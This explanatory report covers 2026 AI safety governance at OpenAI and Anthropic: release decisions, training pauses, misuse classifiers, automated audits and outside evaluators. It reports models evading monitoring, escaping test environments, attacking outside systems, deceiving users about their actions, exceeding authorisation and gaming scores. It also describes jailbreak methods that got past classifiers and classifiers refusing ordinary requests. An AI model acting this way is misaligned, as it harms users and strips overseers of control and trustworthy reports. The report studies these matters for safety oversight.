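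The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

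### GPT-6 Astra: a release with conditions

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that, when a well-protected browser opened a file, took control outside the browser.

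OpenAI had set the capability threshold more than a year earlier, but it published none for the safeguards. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on disallowed cyber requests might be enough when combined with other protections, or too low for a model this dangerous. Without a threshold published in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra passed a test or OpenAI decided afterwards that the result was good enough. OpenAI also did not say in its announcement what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or who had approved the release.

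OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When this happens in ChatGPT or Codex, users may be able to review the action and continue, but when it happens in OpenAI's API, the task stops.

OpenAI also used the July incident to design a test of whether Astra would stay within its instructions. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left breaking into the surrounding security systems as a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, also using simulations, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains, in which an attacker tampers with software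 that other people rely on. Both findings could be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. OpenAI's result is good evidence that Astra would not repeat the July attack in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence that Astra generally respects limits.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, but shelved the release in late September. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in testing and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

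Some of these faults may have come with the model's greater persistence. It was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but it sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within permitted limits.

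If a user asks for a meeting room and every room is full, an older model might give up, while the new one might cancel a colleague's booking and report only that it had found a room. The user would probably be pleased, so a trial based on user ratings could favour the new model, as one had favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o. But in 2026 OpenAI had tests for conduct that a satisfied user might not notice, and it acted on the results.

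Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. OpenAI does not seem to have published what that bar was or when it set it. The company gave up a major launch just before its annual developer conference, though it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. On 18 November OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it had held back.

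### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The public record of these decisions consists largely of OpenAI's own statements and news reports that rely on unnamed sources. It probably omits some launches that went ahead over a safety objection, because the objection might never become public if the launch caused no visible trouble.

| Decision | Was there a criterion beforehand? | Who decided? | Cost of waiting |
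|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | The framework's tests, run in about a week | Leaders reportedly set the date | A later launch |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for sycophancy | Not disclosed | Probably small |
| Training pauses, August 2026 | For Critical capability, but none known for the first pause | Not disclosed | At least two weeks of some training, and "great cost" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | For capability, but only a general standard for safeguards | Leadership, under the framework | Several weeks |
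| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A "bar" with no published figure | Not disclosed | The October launch |

Better evaluations explain part of the change. In 2026 OpenAI could compare two versions of Astra on honesty and obedience to limits, whereas in 2025 GPT-4o had good results and the company had only its testers' impressions of the model's behaviour to weigh against them. But OpenAI overrode the testers' warning, and executives can also ignore the clearer warning that a better test provides. The 2025 rule on behaviour may have helped, because OpenAI adopted it before anyone had a stake in releasing GPT-6.1, but the published accounts of the decision don't mention it.

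The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered as well. The August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, and news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 came eight days after the September escape. But the incidents also showed OpenAI that its models could break out of environments it had thought secure, which would have been a good reason to stop even if no journalist had found out.

OpenAI had also taken precautions without a public scandal. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, too late for the lawsuit to explain the decisions about Astra. The state's attorney general blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the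 public* (2026). A company spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI's training pauses make it more likely that the incidents changed executives' own view of the risk, as well as their concern about how the company looked. OpenAI gave up more with the pauses than with its agreements with outside assessors, and the pauses were much harder for outsiders to observe. If it had acted only to satisfy outsiders, one might expect it to give up more where they could see the result. It announced the agreements on the day of the lawsuit. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four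 assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

There is less evidence that safety staff gained authority over releases. Under the published rules, the Safety Advisory Group still only makes recommendations. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

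Safety staff gained power over daily research. They can now help pause a job within half an hour, and a model needs a safety review to reach the next stage. Jain's public role in explaining the GPT-6.1 decision may also be a sign of higher standing, though it doesn't show that Jain made the decision. The best evidence of authority would be a launch that executives wanted and safety staff prevented. No such case is public, and GPT-6.1 may not qualify because everyone involved may have agreed to hold it back.

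OpenAI has since argued that a company shouldn't have to bear the consequences of such decisions alone. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for shared safety standards. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

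The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between labs and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

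## Shared evaluations and safeguards inside AI labs

OpenAI's safety staff have gained more power over research than over releases. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, safety researchers have built filters, audits and training methods that other teams use, and the company has published how several of them work. Anthropic also had a gatekeeping rule as a backstop, a pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026.

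### Misuse filters and what they cost

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, such as biological weapons, so it is especially dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's initial defence. Researchers write a "constitution" that sets out permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and use it to generate training examples for two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Staff can cover a new threat by changing the constitution and generating more examples.

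*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that these filters added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which limited their use. Testers also found ways around them. They could scatter a forbidden question through a computer program in harmless-looking pieces and ask the model to reassemble it. Or they could have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a classifier reading only the answer would miss the meaning.

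Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but took 50% more computation. They then split the work into two steps. In the newest version, a "linear probe" does a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing, which adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

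| System | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two classifiers | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two steps, no probe | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Two steps with probe | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The probe alone let through roughly 1.4% of a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But its rate of serious weaknesses is based on a single case, so it may not be better than the earlier version. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for that earlier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The new design probably explains only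 part of the fall in refusals, because the pair of classifiers in this comparison already had a refusal rate well below the 2025 figure.

Suppose a company spends $1 million a day on computing to answer 10 million requests. The 2025 filters would cost the product team another $230,000 a day and refuse 38,000 requests. If the pair in the table also added 23% to computing costs, the newest system would add about $8,000 a day and refuse 5,000 requests. A product manager could reasonably object to spending the $230,000, but would have trouble asking the chief executive to remove a protection against biological weapons to save $8,000. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead close to that of Anthropic's 2025 filters.

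Reducing computing costs doesn't resolve every objection. Some refused requests come from toxicologists and students, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a list by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of commercially costly decisions, which includes "crazy aggressive bio filtering".

The filter also saves the product team no work, so the demand for it had to come from an earlier requirement. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) says its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge, pushed it to develop the classifiers.

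### Automated audits

An audit looks for bad behaviour by the model itself, unlike a filter, which blocks known kinds of misuse. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates much of the work of auditing. A researcher describes a situation, such as an assistant at a company discovering that its manager has falsified invoices. An "auditor" model then plays the people and software involved over several turns, and a "judge" model scores the conversation for deception, sycophancy and other faults. According to Anthropic's *Petri* announcement, testing each idea takes minutes of the researcher's own effort.

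Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but it has to keep updating the audits. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. It also added 70 new scenarios. Anthropic notes that evaluations also go out of date when they leak into training data or when models become too capable for them.

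Petri runs on Inspect, a framework for AI evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), as The Decoder reported. Inspect gives AISI some influence over how Anthropic builds and runs tests, but none over what result is good enough for release. Because the framework is open source, a lab that disliked a change could also keep using its own copy. But no Anthropic executive can cut AISI's budget or reassign its staff. Anthropic's own researchers can get a test into the assessment of every new Claude model, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

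### Automated repairs

A safety team has more to offer if it can bring a fix along with a bad test result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find such fixes. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, and assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each.

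An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The researchers discarded methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

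For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the Petri audits. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

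The approach is still attractive because an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. A safety team that found its model deleting files two weeks before launch could start several agents on the problem that evening, provided it already had a good test for the fault. When a fault is new or very rare, the agents have no such test to work towards.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version reached 65% on an alignment score, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise this score, which came from Petri, so the 65% probably overstates how well the method works. If a company trains its models to do well on its main audit, the audit team will need another test to find out whether the models have improved.

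### Four kinds of leverage

Anthropic's dependence on the tools is easy to document. Its alignment assessments use Petri, and its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse rely on classifiers. It is harder to find a case where the people running a tool used that dependence to win an argument. No public account describes Anthropic's safety staff stopping a launch that executives wanted.

The owner of a tool often sees problems first. Cunningham and colleagues found the two weaknesses in the old filters through their own further testing, so they were well placed to say what should replace those filters. Similarly, Anthropic used its audit methods in a joint exercise with OpenAI that revealed reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

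Default settings can become policy even if nobody calls them that. Someone has to choose how suspicious an exchange must look before a classifier blocks it. For several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Raising the refusal rate to 0.2% would stop more attacks but also block more chemistry students with legitimate questions. The wording of the constitution also sets policy, because it determines which questions customers can ask.

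The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also commits the company to classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". A team that wanted to launch a model without comparable classifiers would now have to get the policy changed, which only the board can approve.

The policy gives no figure for robustness, though, and no audit score that would block a release. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them first. The reason is sensible, but the change leaves more to the judgement of whoever interprets the results, as does the unpublished "bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

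### Upkeep and self-review

A team that supplies tools has to support them. For example, Anthropic lets trusted users apply for exemptions from its classifiers, so someone has to handle the applications. If a classifier blocks a vaccine company, the customer will want help the same day, while a strange audit result can wait a day. After a few months of such requests, a safety team may have become a service desk with little time for research. Anthropic has published little about how its safety staff divide their time, so it is unclear how far this has happened. The risk managers at Saxon also had to keep helping people with their tools, but they were not looking for hazards that nobody had seen before.

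Self-review is easier to document. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met a goal for "world-class" internal testing of its safeguards, almost three months early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared the system's findings with those of outsiders, to whom it had offered rewards between April and September. Anthropic also set the goal and judged the comparison itself, but it had published the goal in February, which made it harder to lower the standard afterwards.

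Three outside groups, AISI, its American counterpart and the research group FAR.AI, tested versions of the classifiers by attacking them. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored the conversations, according to a summary page titled *Petri*. Using judges from different companies guards against one Claude model being lenient with another, although all three judges could miss the same problem.

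Chen and colleagues used reviewers more closely related to the agents, since both ran on Opus 4.8. The reviewers checked the agents' code and confirmed suspected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

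### Safety research that improves the product

Some safety tools also make AI more useful, which is a problem for people who worry that AI is advancing too fast. The best-known example is training on human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017) hoped to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which came closer to the desired behaviour. A model learned to predict their choices, and a simulated robot learned to act in ways the model predicted people would prefer. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

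OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. Critics say this removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and drew money and competitors into the field. Paul Christiano replied in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, that other techniques could have made models useful, and that holding this one back would have made later progress more abrupt. He is probably right that someone would soon have used such a fairly simple method anyway. But a delay of even a few years might have been worthwhile, and nobody can measure how long it would have been.

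The method brought safety benefits, because companies also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. But it probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score and found that, across models, results on many safety benchmarks closely followed that score. A company could therefore train a larger model and announce its higher "safety" results as progress, even though they would have risen without any safety research. They urged researchers to concentrate on measures that don't improve automatically with capability.

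A safety test that correlates with capability may still measure something important. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation is a better reason for a small safety team to spend its time on other problems than for dismissing the test, since the rest of the company is already working on capability.

Researchers have since tried to separate the two. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by some of the same researchers, first establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it will say otherwise under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Chen and colleagues cite MASK as an example of a public test for deception. Their own capability check rejects only methods that make a model less capable, so a method that made the model more capable would pass.

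Half an hour of training against sycophancy is unlikely to do much for capability. The agents themselves are a bigger concern, because a company could use similar ones to improve its next model. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to obtain. A safety team that builds good automated researchers may then benefit less from them than its colleagues working on capability do.

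### The pledge behind the tools

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to what the company's models could do. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to pause training if its models improved faster than it could meet the necessary safety procedures. Each set of safeguards had an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic activated ASL-3, which includes the classifiers, in May 2025.

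The policy had already loosened by then. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but released Claude Opus 4 without doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

The February 2026 rewrite removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It also said that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and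 that no company could provide some of the security that higher levels might require on its own. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. The pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Many outsiders were harsher and considered the commitments broken, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

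Anthropic kept its existing safeguards intact, along with its promise to maintain the classifiers whatever competitors do, but it turned the most demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the commitments it had the tools to meet. This is a good argument for enabling work, because a safeguard that is already running and takes few resources to run is easy to keep in a policy. But relying on enabling alone is risky, since the pledge mattered most for dangers that had no such safeguard yet.

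Some formal power remains at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Anthropic's policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.

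For models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, the policy still requires delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. It also allows the company to pause in other circumstances.

After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later delayed training its next model until January. The company was therefore willing to pause without the old pledge, at least after an incident. But its leaders decided when to stop and could decide when to resume, and a safety researcher who wanted a longer pause had no public promise to cite.

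The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to an AI-written summary from Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that is accurate, the thresholds still have some effect.

### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next month, six people from METR received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can talk to Anthropic's staff much as colleagues would, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

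Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the top level when Anthropic announced the scheme. Work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was at an early stage. Days before the announcement,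 Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so METR's terms may partly result from bargaining.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can remove its evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), written before the details were public, SE Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's conditions require evaluators to be financially independent, so METR doesn't depend on Anthropic in the way NASA's safety engineers depended on the shuttle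 programme. But METR does need Anthropic to grant it access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it writes.

METR has been willing to criticise. According to Zvi, that autumn it questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A harder test of that willingness would be whether METR disputed Anthropic's conclusion shortly before a major launch.

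By early December 2026, METR's terms at Anthropic were stronger than those OpenAI had given its four assessors. The announced terms make it more likely that an unwelcome finding will reach the public, but they do not let METR stop a release. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. If METR's six evaluators found a week before launch that Anthropic's audits had missed a serious fault, they could publish a warning, but Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to launch.
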